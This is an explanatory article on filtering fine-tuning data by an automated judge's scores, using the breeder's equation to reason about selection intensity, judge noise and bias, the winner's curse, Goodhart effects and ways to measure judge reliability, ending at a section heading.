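# What filtering fine-tuning data by an automated judge's score selects for

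## What a judge filter does, and how breeders describe selection

Judge filtering is a way to choose examples for fine-tuning a language model. An automated judge, usually another language model, scores every candidate example, and developers train only on those that score above a cutoff. They filter because a model can learn bad habits from bad examples, and they use an automated judge because nobody can check a million examples by hand. Breeders of cattle and crops have studied a similar procedure for about a century. They breed from the part of a population that measures best and observe the next generation. They found that it usually improves less than they would expect from the measurements, and that it also changes in traits the breeders weren't selecting for. Both effects probably have counterparts in training data.

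### Fine-tuning on prompts and responses

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. Developers then turn it into a usable assistant through several stages, together called post-training. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists supervised fine-tuning, which teaches format and basic instruction following; preference fine-tuning, which moves the model's style toward what people like; and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can verify. The judge filters discussed here prepare data for supervised fine-tuning.

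Each example in supervised fine-tuning is a pair, a prompt x and a response y. Training adjusts the model so that the response becomes more probable given the prompt. For a response of n tokens, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the quantity that training reduces as

L = −(1/n) Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where the sum runs over the tokens of the response. The prompt supplies context, and the model receives no training signal for predicting it.

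This formula has no term for quality. Training on a correct response with three paragraphs of padding pushes the model toward both the correct answer and the padding. A developer who wants the model to imitate only good responses has to do that by choosing which examples to train on.

### Two kinds of judge

The simpler kind of judge is a general-purpose language model. The developer gives it a prompt containing the example, the grading scale, and the qualities to look for, and it returns a grade. The other kind is a reward model, a language model that developers train on comparisons between responses to return a single number for each response. In the common Bradley–Terry form, training fits the number r so that the probability of a person preferring response a to response b equals 1/(1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))). This probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so a reward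 of 2 has no meaning by itself.

*Fixing It in Post* (2025), a comparison of post-training datasets, used both a reward model and a prompted model as judges. The reward model, built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, scored single-turn conversations. The original scoring software could not handle multi-turn conversations, so a prompted 70-billion-parameter Llama model graded those from 0 to 5. On the single-turn part of Tulu, an open fine-tuning collection, the reward scores formed a rough bell curve, mostly between −6 and +6 with a peak between +1 and +2. A grader limited to six whole-number marks cannot spread examples out that finely, so large groups of them will tie.

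The boundary between the two kinds has blurred. Some newer reward models write an assessment before giving a score, and Lambert puts these "generative" reward models and prompted judges under one heading.

### The filter, step by step

Developers first assemble a pool of candidate examples. They may collect responses that people wrote or, as is now more common in published recipes, have a model generate responses to a list of prompts. The judge then scores every example in the pool. The developers apply a cut, keeping either the examples above a fixed score or the top share of the pool, and fine-tune on what remains. Breeders call this kind of cut truncation selection. In *AlpaGasus*, an early and much-copied instance, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT grade examples from 0 to 5 and kept those at 4.5 or above. *ICLHerd* (2026) still describes judge-based selection as rating each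 training example and keeping the high scorers.

*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of open Japanese models. The judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which rated each response on a five-point scale for accuracy, fluency, detail, relevance and overall quality. Only responses that scored 5 on all five criteria entered the training set. In two-turn conversations, the judge rated each turn separately, and if the second fell short, the team kept only the first. The judge was mostly rating its own output, because gpt-oss-120b had also written the reasoning in nearly all of these examples and the final answers in most of them.

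It is hard to tell from the published counts how strict that rule is. From 50,000 prompts in one mathematics collection, 27,040 responses remained after filtering at the low setting for reasoning effort and 35,774 at the medium setting. But two other filters ran before the quality filter, one for broken formatting and one for questions about the model itself, so the losses give only an upper limit on how many responses the quality filter removed.

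*LegalOne* (2026), a report on models for legal reasoning, describes a similar rule with a cutoff lower on its scale. A general language model scored each combination of prompt, reasoning and answer from 1 to 10 on several dimensions, and the developers discarded every sample with an overall score or any subscore below 7. As with the LLM-jp rule, a strength in one dimension can't make up for a weakness in another. Breeders call this kind of rule independent culling levels. They distinguish it from an index, which adds up the traits, so a cow with poor legs can stay in the herd if she produces enough milk.

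*Bagpiper* (2026), a report on an audio model, describes a filter that kept samples whose average score over five rubric dimensions exceeded 3. With Qwen3-235B-A22B as judge, the filter kept about 75% of the pool. The developers then scored the same pool with gpt-oss-120b, and the filter kept every sample, with three quarters of the averages at 4.75 or higher. They chose the Qwen model for that reason. Because the same threshold can keep very different shares of a pool under different judges, the share kept describes a filter better than the threshold does.

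Other teams set no threshold and keep the best of several responses to each prompt. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) took prompts from public datasets, regenerated the answers with several open models, and used a reward model, Skywork-Gemma2-27B, to choose the best one. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) sampled multiple chat responses from a single model, GLM-5, and chose among them with a generative reward model, but doesn't state how many it sampled. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) largely follows the same recipe for chat, with responses from newer models. That report also describes removing every response shorter than 5,000 tokens from its reasoning data, which requires no judge.

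Filtering fine-tuning data by a judge's score may change its length, subject matter or tone without anyone having decided that it should, whereas people who filter by length know what they are changing. For example, *Fixing It in Post* suggests that keeping only the Tulu conversations with a reward of at least 0 or 1 may produce a cleaner dataset, and one dominated by mathematics and coding.

### The breeder's problem

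A dairy farmer who wants the next generation of cows to give more milk can measure how much each cow gives in a year. This is the cow's measured value (geneticists say phenotypic value). A high yield may come from good genes, but it may also come from good pasture, a mild winter or a scale that reads too high, none of which a calf inherits. A cow's breeding value is the part of her superiority or inferiority that appears on average in her offspring, after adjusting for each parent supplying only half the genes. The farmer can't observe breeding value directly and has to select on yield.

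Suppose, with invented figures, that the herd averages 8,000 kilograms a year and the cows the farmer keeps for breeding average 9,000. The difference of 1,000 kilograms is the selection differential, S. Suppose also that genes which pass on in this way account for 30% of the variance in yield, a typical figure for milk. Breeders call that fraction the heritability, h². If the farmer has chosen the bulls as well as the cows, so that S is 1,000 for both parents, the daughters should average 300 kilograms more than the old herd under the same conditions. This gain is the response, R. Bulls give no milk, so breeders judge them by their female relatives. If the bulls are only average, S averaged over both parents drops to 500 and the expected gain to 150.

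In words, the response equals the heritability times the selection differential. In symbols,

R = h²S.

This is the breeder's equation, usually attributed to Jay Lush, an animal scientist at Iowa State College who published *Animal Breeding Plans* in 1937. The standard modern treatment is *Introduction to Quantitative Genetics*, which Douglas Falconer first published in 1960 and later revised with Trudy Mackay.

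The reasoning behind it is short. Write the measured value as P = A + E, where A is the breeding value and E is everything else, and suppose that A and E are uncorrelated. If one plots breeding value against measured value and the points follow a straight line, the slope of that line is Cov(A, P)/Var(P). Because E has no covariance with A, the slope reduces to Var(A)/Var(P), which is h². Parents that measure S above the average therefore have breeding values that average h²S above it, and the offspring inherit that average. (The square is there because h alone denotes the correlation between breeding value and measured value.)

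Heritability describes one population in one set of conditions, and is not a fixed property of a trait. If the farmer gives every cow the same feed, Var(E) shrinks and h² rises, although no gene has changed. h² falls if the cows are all close relatives, because Var(A) shrinks, even if the farmer weighs the milk carefully.

### From cows to training examples

The terms carry over as follows.

| Breeding | Judge filtering |
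|---|---|
| The herd | The pool |
| Measured value (milk yield) | The judge's score |
| Breeding value | Quality: what the developer wants from an example, as a careful check would establish it |
| Keeping the best milkers | The cut |
| Selection differential, S | Mean score of the kept examples minus mean score of the pool |
| Heritability, h² | Two separate quantities, quality share and transmission |
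| The next generation | The fine-tuned model |
| Response, R | The change in the quality of the model's own responses |

The split in heritability is the largest change. In cattle, h² converts superiority in measured yield into superiority in breeding value, and the calculation ends there because breeding value is defined as what the offspring receive. But a training example can be good without improving the model, for instance because the model could already do what the example shows or because it saw too few examples of that kind.

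One number therefore has to describe the measuring side. The quality share is the fraction of the variance in scores that is due to quality. Like heritability it depends on the population: a judge that separates good from bad in a mixed pool may have a low quality share in a pool where nearly everything is good. A second number describes the training side. Transmission is the fraction of a trait's selection differential in the data that appears in the fine-tuned model. For quality the two combine as

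gain in the kept data = quality share × S

gain in the model = transmission × quality share × S.

In an invented pool of 100,000 prompt and response pairs, the judge's scores average 6.0 out of 10. The kept examples average 8.1, so S is 2.1 points. If the quality share is 0.4, the kept examples are better than the pool by 0.84 points of actual quality, and the other 1.26 points come from noise and other features that raise the judge's score. If transmission is 0.5, the model improves by 0.42 points, a fifth of what a developer would expect from the training set's average score alone.

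### Where the mapping is loose

Each selected example enters the training set whole, with no second parent to dilute it, so the halving that the dairy farmer faces does not occur. Filtering also lacks recombination, which over several generations can give a breeder animals better than any in the founding herd. A single filtering pass can only pick examples that are already in the pool.

The fine-tuned model is also an unusual kind of offspring, because it learns which responses follow which prompts rather than averaging its data. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) states a theorem for the ideal case, in which a model trained on next-token prediction over filtered text recovers that text's probabilities if it is flexible enough to represent them, and otherwise comes as close as it can. Suppose half of the kept responses to a certain type of question use bulleted lists. A model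 that had learned this perfectly and sampled its responses at random from what it had learned would use lists about half the time. If it always took the most probable next token, it might use them every time or never. And if the lists all occur in answers about software, the model may use them only there. A trait's average over the data is then a poor predictor of its average over the model's responses, and transmission can differ between traits and even exceed 1. Real fine-tuning is even further from the ideal case, since it uses limited data and starts from a model that already has habits.

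Breeders calculating S count a parent with ten calves ten times, and filtered data needs a similar correction. Liu and colleagues repeated one small set of safety examples 16 times in their training mix, but used less than a quarter of the text that passed the filter from some large sources. Response length can also affect how much an example counts. The formula in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* divides by the number of tokens in the response, which gives each response equal weight. Software that averages over all the tokens in a batch gives a 2,000-token response ten times the weight of a 200-token one. Calculating S by counting every kept example once can miss both effects.

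To measure R, a breeder compares the daughters of selected parents with the daughters that an unselected herd would have produced. The matching baseline for a filter is a second model, fine-tuned in the same way on a random sample from the pool that is the same size as the filtered set. Comparing the model trained on filtered data with the model before fine-tuning would attribute to the filter everything that fine-tuning does by itself.

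Selection theory has only very recently been applied to language models. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* dates from April 2026. In November, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived a version of the Price equation for models in training. The Price equation comes from evolutionary biology and is more general than the breeder's equation. They tested it on reinforcement learning, which reweights a model's own responses rather than filtering a dataset. Most of what the breeder's equation implies about filtering fine-tuning data by a judge's score is still inference by analogy. The equation makes definite predictions about how much filtering improves quality and which other traits change with it, but these have to be checked against measurements of models trained on filtered data.

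## Calculate how much quality a cut on a noisy score can gain

By the breeder's equation, a cut raises average quality by the quality share times S, the selection differential of the score. Developers can calculate S only after scoring the pool and making the cut, but it would help to know before then whether the filter is worth running. Breeders estimate S in advance by multiplying a factor for how strictly they select by a factor for how much the measurements vary.

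### The gain formula

Let Q be the quality of an example and J the judge's score for it. Suppose that average quality rises with the score along a straight line. The slope of that line is

b = Cov(Q, J)/Var(J) = r · σ(Q)/σ(J),

where r is the correlation between quality and score and σ stands for a standard deviation. Examples that score S above the pool on average are therefore better than the pool by bS. Now write S as i · σ(J). The factor i is the selection intensity, which is the selection differential measured in standard deviations of the score. Substituting gives

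gain in quality = i · r · σ(Q).

The spread of the scores cancels out, so the formula works equally well for a five-point scale and for a reward model whose units mean nothing. The last factor is easy to overlook, but if nearly all the examples in a pool are equally good, selecting among them gains very little even with a perfect judge.

When the score is quality plus an error uncorrelated with quality, r² equals the quality share, and the result is the same as before. *Enhancing Genetic Gain through Genomic Selection* gives the breeders' version, which has the same three factors divided by the length of a breeding cycle. A single filtering pass has no breeding cycle, so it doesn't need the division. Breeders call r the accuracy of selection, and it equals h, the square root of heritability, when they select each plant or animal on its own measurements.

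### How strict a cut is

If the scores follow a normal distribution, the intensity depends only on p, the share of the pool that the developers keep:

i = φ(x)/p.

Here x is the cutoff, in standard deviations above the mean, and φ(x) is the height of the standard normal curve at that point. For the top 20%, x is 0.84, the curve has a height of 0.280, and i is 1.40. Mackay (2020), in *Selection intensity*, a manual for plant breeders, reduces the calculation to one line of the statistics language R, dnorm(qnorm(1-p))/p. (This is Ian Mackay, not the Trudy Mackay of the genetics textbook.)

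In a large pool, keeping the top 20% is the same as keeping everything more than 0.84 standard deviations above the mean. In a small group, however, the same share gives a weaker selection. The best of ten candidates averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean in Mackay's simulation, whereas the top tenth of a very large pool averages 1.755. Recipes that choose the best of a few responses to each prompt therefore select less intensely than recipes that keep the same share of a large pool.

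Groen Kennisnet's *9.5.1 Appendix*, an online table for students of animal breeding, gives the intensity of a filter that removes only the worst examples as the intensity for the share removed times the ratio of removed to kept. The *Bagpiper* filter kept about 75% of its pool. The intensity for the 25% removed is 1.271 if scores are normal, so the filter's intensity would have been 1.271 × 25/75, or 0.42, if its scores had been normal.

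### An invented pool, worked through

In the invented pool of 100,000 prompt and response pairs, scores averaged 6.0 out of 10 and the kept examples averaged 8.1. Those figures fit a cut that keeps the top 20% of scores with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, since 1.40 × 1.5 is 2.1. It is simpler from here on to use the standard deviation of the score as the unit, so that the variance of the score is 1. Suppose, again by invention, that this variance has three uncorrelated parts:

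- quality, 0.40
- stable bias, 0.20, which recurs every time the judge scores the same example but does not reflect quality (extra marks for length, perhaps)
- noise, 0.40, which changes from one scoring to the next

Quality, bias and noise each rise among the kept examples in proportion to their share of the score's variance. The average score rises by 1.40, of which 0.56 is quality, 0.28 is bias and 0.56 is noise, so 60% of the apparent gain is bias and noise.

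The filter is still useful. Quality has a standard deviation of 0.63 in the pool (the square root of 0.40), so a rise of 0.56 is 0.89 of a standard deviation. An example with the kept set's average quality would be better than about 81% of the pool. A perfect judge keeping the same number of examples would have raised quality by 1.40 standard deviations, so the noisy judge achieves 63% of the possible gain. This percentage is r. It is higher than the quality share of 40%, which is the part of the rise in scores that is real.

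Under these assumptions, only about half of the 20,000 kept examples are among the 20,000 best in the pool, and about one in seven is below the pool's average quality.

### Stricter cuts gain less and less

| Share kept | Examples left | Intensity | Gain in quality | Gain in standard deviations of quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,000 | 0.798 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 20,000 | 1.400 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
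| 10% | 10,000 | 1.755 | 0.70 | 1.11 |
| 5% | 5,000 | 2.063 | 0.83 | 1.30 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 2.665 | 1.07 | 1.69 |

Keeping the best 1% of the pool instead of the best half discards 98% of that half and multiplies the gain by 3.3. Keeping 10% instead of 20% halves the data and raises the gain by a quarter. The return shrinks further as the cut gets stricter. Mackay calculates that selecting the best one in a million instead of the best two adds only 3%. He thinks breeders don't know this well enough and advises them to be "smarter not bigger".

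The main way to make a filter smarter is to raise r. If the developers in the example could remove all the noise from their scores but not the bias, the quality share would rise from 0.40 to 0.67. Keeping 20% would then gain 0.72, slightly more than keeping 10% gains with the noisy scores, and would leave twice as much training data. Plant breeders make a similar trade when they select for yield, which has low heritability. Mackay notes that growing each line in several plots is usually more efficient, even though it means testing fewer lines. How much repeated scoring helps a judge depends on how much of the error is noise, which developers have to measure.

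The table describes the data and not the model, which may learn little from a thousand examples however good they are.

### Regression to the mean and the winner's curse

Suppose the judge scores the 20,000 kept examples again. Their average would fall from 8.1 to about 7.3 through regression to the mean, because the cut favoured examples with lucky first scores, and their luck on the second scoring would be only average. The judge's stable bias would remain, so 7.3 would still be too high. A careful check of quality on the same scale would put the average at about 6.8.

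The overstatement that comes from choosing the highest of several noisy estimates is called the winner's curse, after auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated the lot's value. It can occur even if the judge is right on average across the whole pool, and it grows as the cut gets stricter. In the invented pool, scores overstate the gain by 0.48 among the top half and by 1.60 among the top hundredth, so the training set with the higher average score also has the less accurate average.

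Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, treat this as the most basic form of Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure becomes less reliable once people select on it. They call this form regressional Goodhart and argue that no choice of measure avoids it, because selecting on an inexact measure always selects for its errors too. This form is fairly harmless because, although the kept examples are worse than their scores suggest, a stricter cut still raises their average quality.

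### A test on self-improving language models

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, built a model of selection on the breeder's equation and tested it in October 2026 by selecting instructions rather than training data. In their main experiments, a Qwen language model starts with a one-sentence instruction for a task, looks at four of its own failures and writes four new versions of the instruction. The loop scores these on a small set of test items and adopts the best one if it beats the current instruction. It then repeats the process from whichever instruction it kept. The loop uses the chosen instruction unchanged and involves no fine-tuning, so the experiments bear on measurement in the breeder's equation but not on transmission.

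The tasks were classifying questions (TREC), classifying bank customers' queries (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). For each task, Hu and Tang set aside 600 items that the loop never used for selection, and used accuracy on them as a proxy for true quality.

In their model, the measured improvement of each version is its true improvement plus two errors. One error is common to all four versions, because the loop compares them with the same current instruction on the same items. It cannot affect which version wins. The other belongs to the single version. If s² is the variance of the true improvements and e² the variance of the individual errors, the counterpart of the quality share is h² = s²/(s² + e²). The winner's measured lead over the average of its group then splits into

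true lead = h² × σ × 1.03

overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × 1.03,

where σ is the square root of s² + e², and 1.03 is the intensity of choosing the best of four. More test items make e² smaller, which raises h² and shrinks the overstatement.

To check the model, Hu and Tang took runs in which they had scored every version on the held-out items. They split those items in two, chose the winner of each group on one part and measured its lead on both. Across nine settings and selection sets of 8 to 256 items, the predicted ratio of true to measured lead differed from the observed ratio by an average of 0.034 when they used the actual distribution of true effects, and 0.064 when they used a normal distribution. The normal version overestimated this ratio where a few disastrous rewrites gave the distribution heavy tails. With 16 items, the winner's true lead was between 1% and 51% of its measured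 lead, depending on the setting.

The agreement is good, but the model's inputs came from the same data as the ratios it was meant to match. A harder test used loops that ran on their own small selection sets, with a prior Hu and Tang had fixed beforehand from pilot runs. With 16 items, measured gains for changes adopted in the first round exceeded true gains by 9.1 points on average, and the model predicted 9.0. The match was much worse for individual settings such as Banking77, where the overstatement was 12.9 points and the model predicted 7.0. A developer could rely on such a calculation for the rough size of the winner's curse, but not to correct the result of one particular filter.

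The pre-registered part of the study followed complete runs of the loop, with eight repetitions in each of four settings. With 16 selection items, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on those items than on held-out items. With 256 selection items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. On Banking77 with 16 items, the reported improvement was 12.5 points, but held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points. The larger set also led to better instructions on TREC, where the smaller model's true gain rose from 13.7 to 24.2 points, but it made no clear difference on GSM8K.

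Hu and Tang tried three rules to make the loops more cautious. The first adopted a new version only if a significance test favoured it. The second chose the winner on half of the items and required it to win again on the other half. The third used the pilot runs to shrink each measured gain toward its expected value and adopted the version only if the shrunken gain was still positive. None of these rules improved whole runs. With 16 items, the shrinkage rule ended 2.1 points below adopting the best scorer, and the two-halves rule ended 1.6 points below, though neither difference is statistically clear. The significance test lost 7.4 and 12.3 points on TREC with the two model sizes. In separate evaluations on fresh items, the calibrated thresholds had made better decisions, mostly by adopting fewer changes. Hu and Tang suggest that a loop that reuses its items may already resist changes, because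 a current instruction with a lucky score is hard to beat, but they did not isolate that mechanism.

A one-pass filter doesn't have this complication, because an example's score doesn't depend on which examples the developers accepted before it. But shrinkage wouldn't improve the filter either, because shrinking every score toward the pool's average by the same factor leaves the ranking, and therefore the top 20%, unchanged. It would only make the reported gain more accurate.

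A program can check the answers to Hu and Tang's tasks, so using more items removes nearly all of the error. But scoring an example repeatedly with a judge removes only the noise, not the judge's stable bias.

The remedy that worked best in the study was to score the first and the latest instruction on 64 items not used for selection. This removed the average bias from the reported gain, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points. A developer can similarly check a random sample of kept examples and a random sample of the pool carefully. In the invented example, checking 200 of each would estimate the gain of 0.56 with a standard error of about 0.06, provided the checks are accurate. That is precise enough to show that the apparent gain of 1.40 is wrong.

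### Scores with only a few values

The intensity table assumes continuous scores, which judges rarely produce. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three judges score the same 15,406 responses from UltraFeedback, a public collection with several models' answers to each prompt, and varied only the form of the verdict. Asked for a score from 0 to 100, the judges used at most 37 of the 101 possible values and mostly chose multiples of five. By the paper's measure, which accounts for how often each value occurs, this scale was equivalent to 7 to 12 equally used levels, and a scale from 1 to 5 was equivalent to about 3 or 4.

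Ties matter most among the top scores, where the cut falls. With about four responses to each prompt, two or more tied for the best score on 77–78% of prompts when the judge could only accept or reject, and on 40–47% when it used the 0–100 scale. The filter then picks at random among the tied responses. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) also found ties in 67% of comparisons between responses to the same prompt.

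Suppose that 35% of the invented pool shares the judge's top mark, and the developers want to keep only 20% of the pool. They have to draw those examples at random from the 35%. The formula then gives an intensity of 1.058, the value for keeping 35%, and a gain of 0.42 instead of 0.56. Keeping 1% would also gain 0.42, because a stricter cut within the top mark only discards more examples at random.

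Judges often give many responses scores near the top of the scale. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), the responses that people preferred often received more than 8 out of 10, and the ones they rejected scored only slightly lower. It is hard to predict which judge will have this problem. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), Qwen3-235B-A22B and gpt-oss-120b graded solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. Qwen's scores piled up near 10, while those of gpt-oss-120b covered much of the scale. The *Bagpiper* developers had found the reverse with the same two models on descriptions of audio. The crowding seems to depend on the combination of judge, prompt and material, so developers need to check how scores are distributed in their own pool before they choose a cut.

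Gondara and colleagues then fine-tuned 66 small models, using scores from one of the judges. Models trained on selected data generally beat models trained on a random choice of the same size, but no scoring format reliably beat another. Accept-or-reject scoring did worse than the 1–5 scale in all 12 comparisons, as the formula would predict, but the margins were too small for the experiment to confirm a difference. The advantage over random data did not grow with stricter cuts, although the table implies that it would. At least three of the four evaluating judges confirmed an advantage only when the developers kept 50% or 25% of the prompts, never at 10%. With the 1–5 scale, the advantage was smaller at 25% than at 50% under every evaluating judge. Only 400 examples remained at 10%, so small training sets may explain this, rather than worse selection. These results are a reason not to read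 the table as a forecast for the trained model.

### Errors with heavy tails

Ties stop a strict cut from gaining more. Very large errors can make it lose what a milder cut had gained.

An example can get an extreme score through high quality, a large judging error in its favour, or some of both. When quality and error are normally distributed, large values become rare so quickly that some of both is the most likely explanation, and expected quality therefore keeps rising with the score. Very large values are much less rare in a heavy-tailed distribution, where the probability of exceeding a given value eventually falls more slowly than any exponential curve. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an online essay, explains that when the error is heavy-tailed, an extreme score most likely comes from a single huge error on an ordinary example.

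*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a version of this for keeping every item that scores above a threshold, assuming that error and quality are independent. If the error is heavy-tailed and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of quality, the average quality of the kept items returns to the pool's average as the threshold rises. If the error has a light tail, such as a normal one, and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the kept items rises without limit.

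El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, examined how quality changes as the cut goes from mild to extreme. With normal errors in the score, quality rose steadily as the cut became stricter. With exponential errors and a maximum possible quality, it rose to a plateau. With power-law errors, which have a much heavier tail, it rose and then dropped sharply. In that last case, a high correlation between score and quality gives little protection. By their rule of thumb, keeping less than the top 49% can be counterproductive even at a correlation of 0.9. They derived the rule for small errors, so it gives no usable figure for a correlation of 0.63.

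A small group of wrongly scored examples has the same effect at the cuts developers use. Suppose 1% of the invented pool gets 5 standard deviations added to its score for a reason unrelated to quality, such as a phrase that exploits a flaw in a reward model, and the other examples are unchanged.

| Share kept | Gain without the flaw | Gain with the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 20% | 0.56 | 0.54 |
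| 10% | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 5% | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| 2% | 0.97 | 0.54 |
| 1% | 1.07 | 0.10 |

The flawed examples make up 5% of the top 20% and nearly all of the top 1%. Developers who checked only the overall correlation between score and quality would hardly notice them, because the correlation only falls from 0.63 to 0.57.

A judge limited to marks out of ten can't give such extreme scores. Ties help here, because the flawed examples would share the top mark with good ones. If 5% of the pool had that mark, about one in five examples drawn at random from it would be flawed, however strict the cut. Reward models have no such ceiling, so this problem is more likely with them.

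Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the rewards from two open reward models and mostly did not find them. One model, Starling 7B-alpha, gave close to normally distributed rewards to 16,000 short texts from a Llama chat model, but its results on random strings of tokens were ambiguous. This is mildly reassuring for ordinary pools, but the tests measured rewards rather than errors, and a sample of 16,000 texts reveals little about the far tail of a pool of millions.

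The assumption of independence is probably the weaker one. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which strict selection fails even though the error at every level of quality is either zero or normally distributed with mean zero. The judge scores very good and very bad examples exactly but makes large errors on mediocre ones. The highest scores then go almost entirely to mediocre examples, because large errors are far more common than extraordinary quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that if the errors have their heaviest tails on the worst examples, a strict enough cut leaves a set worse than the pool. A judge that usually gives wrong proofs low scores but sometimes gives one a very high score would make errors of this kind.

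A reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objected that independent noise is the wrong model, because a measure that works on ordinary cases may have no relation to the goal on unusual ones. Manheim and Garrabrant call this extremal Goodhart and compare it to a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than those it was built for. In all these cases, anyone using a judge filter needs to know whether quality keeps rising with the score at the top of the pool. An average over all the kept examples can hide this, so it is better to check the highest scores separately. In the flawed pool, a careful check of 100 examples from the top 1% would show that they are barely better than the pool as a whole, although the formula gives a gain of 1.07.

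## Measure how reliable the judge's scores are

In the invented pool, the correlation between score and quality is assumed to be 0.63, but developers of a real filter have to estimate it. Estimating it directly requires careful labels, which are expensive. Scoring some examples again costs much less and reveals part of the judge's error, so it makes sense to start there and collect labels last. All the comparisons need a random sample of the pool taken before filtering.

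### Four comparisons

The invented judge's stable bias makes up 0.20 of the score's variance. Suppose that 0.04 of this changes when developers reword the judge's instructions, that another 0.06 changes when they switch to a different judge, and that all judges share the remaining 0.10. The comparisons then give these results:

| What developers compare | Result | Errors that lower it |
|---|---|---|
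| Two scorings by one judge with the same instructions | 0.60 | Noise |
| Two scorings by one judge with different wordings | 0.56 | Noise, effects of wording |
| Scores from two judges with different wordings | 0.50 | Noise, effects of wording, bias peculiar to one judge |
| Scores and careful labels | 0.40 | All errors, including bias that judges share |

The top three rows show correlations between scores, so anything the two scores have in common counts as signal, including shared bias. Only the last comparison measures the quality share, because a careful label comes from a different source and doesn't contain the judges' bias.

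The last result, 0.40, is the square of the score's correlation with an accurate label (0.63). Developers have to square this correlation because the label has no error. Two scorings both contain errors, so their correlation already equals the share of variance that recurs.

The gap between the top and bottom rows also appears in cattle breeding. Breeders call the correlation between a cow's milk yields in different years repeatability, and it is usually higher than heritability. For example, a cow that has lost part of her udder to an infection gives less milk every year, but her calves don't inherit the damage.

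One pilot can supply everything except the labels. If three judges each score 200 examples twice under each of three wordings, the pilot takes 3,600 calls. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) recommends a small pilot of this kind, in which every judge scores every example under every wording.

### Score the same examples again

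Reliability is the fraction of the score's variance that recurs when the judge scores the same examples again. The usual measure of it is the intraclass correlation. Suppose the judge scores each example n times. Let W be the variance among the scores of a single example, averaged over all the examples, and let M be the variance of the examples' mean scores. Noise adds W/n to M, so the variance that recurs is B = M − W/n, and

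intraclass correlation = B/(B + W).

If each example in the invented pool were scored four times, the variance of the examples' mean scores (M) would be 0.70, and the average variance among repeated scores of the same example (W) would be 0.40. The variance between examples (B) is then M − W/4 = 0.60, and the intraclass correlation, B/(B + W), is also 0.60. Scoring 500 examples twice each would estimate this correlation with a standard error of about 0.03.

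Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured reliability in June 2026 using 29 tasks and scoring each answer 50 times. Reliability was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini, both older models by then. Yagubyan chose two strong, closely matched answers to each task, and their average scores were 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. B is small when nearly all the answers score close to 9, so the same judges would probably be more reliable on a mixed pool.

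Repeated scores can also be very stable. In *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions whose answers are lists of facts, gpt-oss-120b gave 86–90% of answers the same score in all five runs, and the models' overall scores changed by at most 0.0017. Stable overall scores are weak evidence that a filter is reliable, because noise cancels out across thousands of answers, while a filter decides on each example separately. Messing's breakdown of safety ratings, in which repeated calls account for less than 0.5% of the variance, also concerns the average over all items. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports that for two models that were nearly equal overall, 21.2% of the outcomes on single prompts changed in an identical rerun of a benchmark's judge.

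*LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) is a closer parallel to filtering. In it, a judge scored eight versions of each of 39 tables three times. All three scores agreed in 69% of cases, but the set of top-scoring versions was the same each time for only 16 of the 39 tables.

Developers can make repeated scores agree by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model samples its output. At a temperature of zero, the model always takes the most probable next token. This doesn't remove all the error, because part of what was noise becomes stable bias. A judge that used to give the same answer sometimes a 6 and sometimes an 8 will now give it the same score every time. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) describes an early trial in which a judge's scores were identical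 across two runs. The reliability was therefore 1.00, and would have been 1.00 however bad the judge was.

### Reword the instructions

Yagubyan also rewrote the instructions without changing their meaning and had the judges compare the two answers to each of ten tasks. The answer that won most of the 20 repeated comparisons changed in 5 of 20 cases.

A low temperature can make this problem worse. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, separated the effect of wording from noise in over a million verdicts. When they lowered the temperature of a Qwen judge from 1 to 0, their measure of disagreement between repeated calls fell from 0.354 to 0.006, while the part due to wording rose from 0.011 to 0.054. They explain this with a simple model. If a judge picks answer A in 60% of calls under one wording and in 40% under another, then at a temperature of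 zero it picks A every time under the first and never under the second.

They also found that noise can look like an effect of wording. In a control where all the wordings were actually identical, the uncorrected measure with two calls per wording was 0.041, although the true value was zero. Subtracting the expected contribution of noise removed the apparent effect. To guard against this, developers can score examples at least twice with each wording and check whether scores from different wordings correlate less than scores from the same wording.

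Two or three wordings of the judge's prompt give only a rough estimate of reliability. Zhu simulated studies with three wordings and found that the estimated dependability of a single wording ranged from 0.67 to 0.99, even when the true effect was the same in every study. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, suggests using six to ten wordings, all with the same scoring criteria. Adding a criterion would change what the scores measure.

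### Bring in other judges

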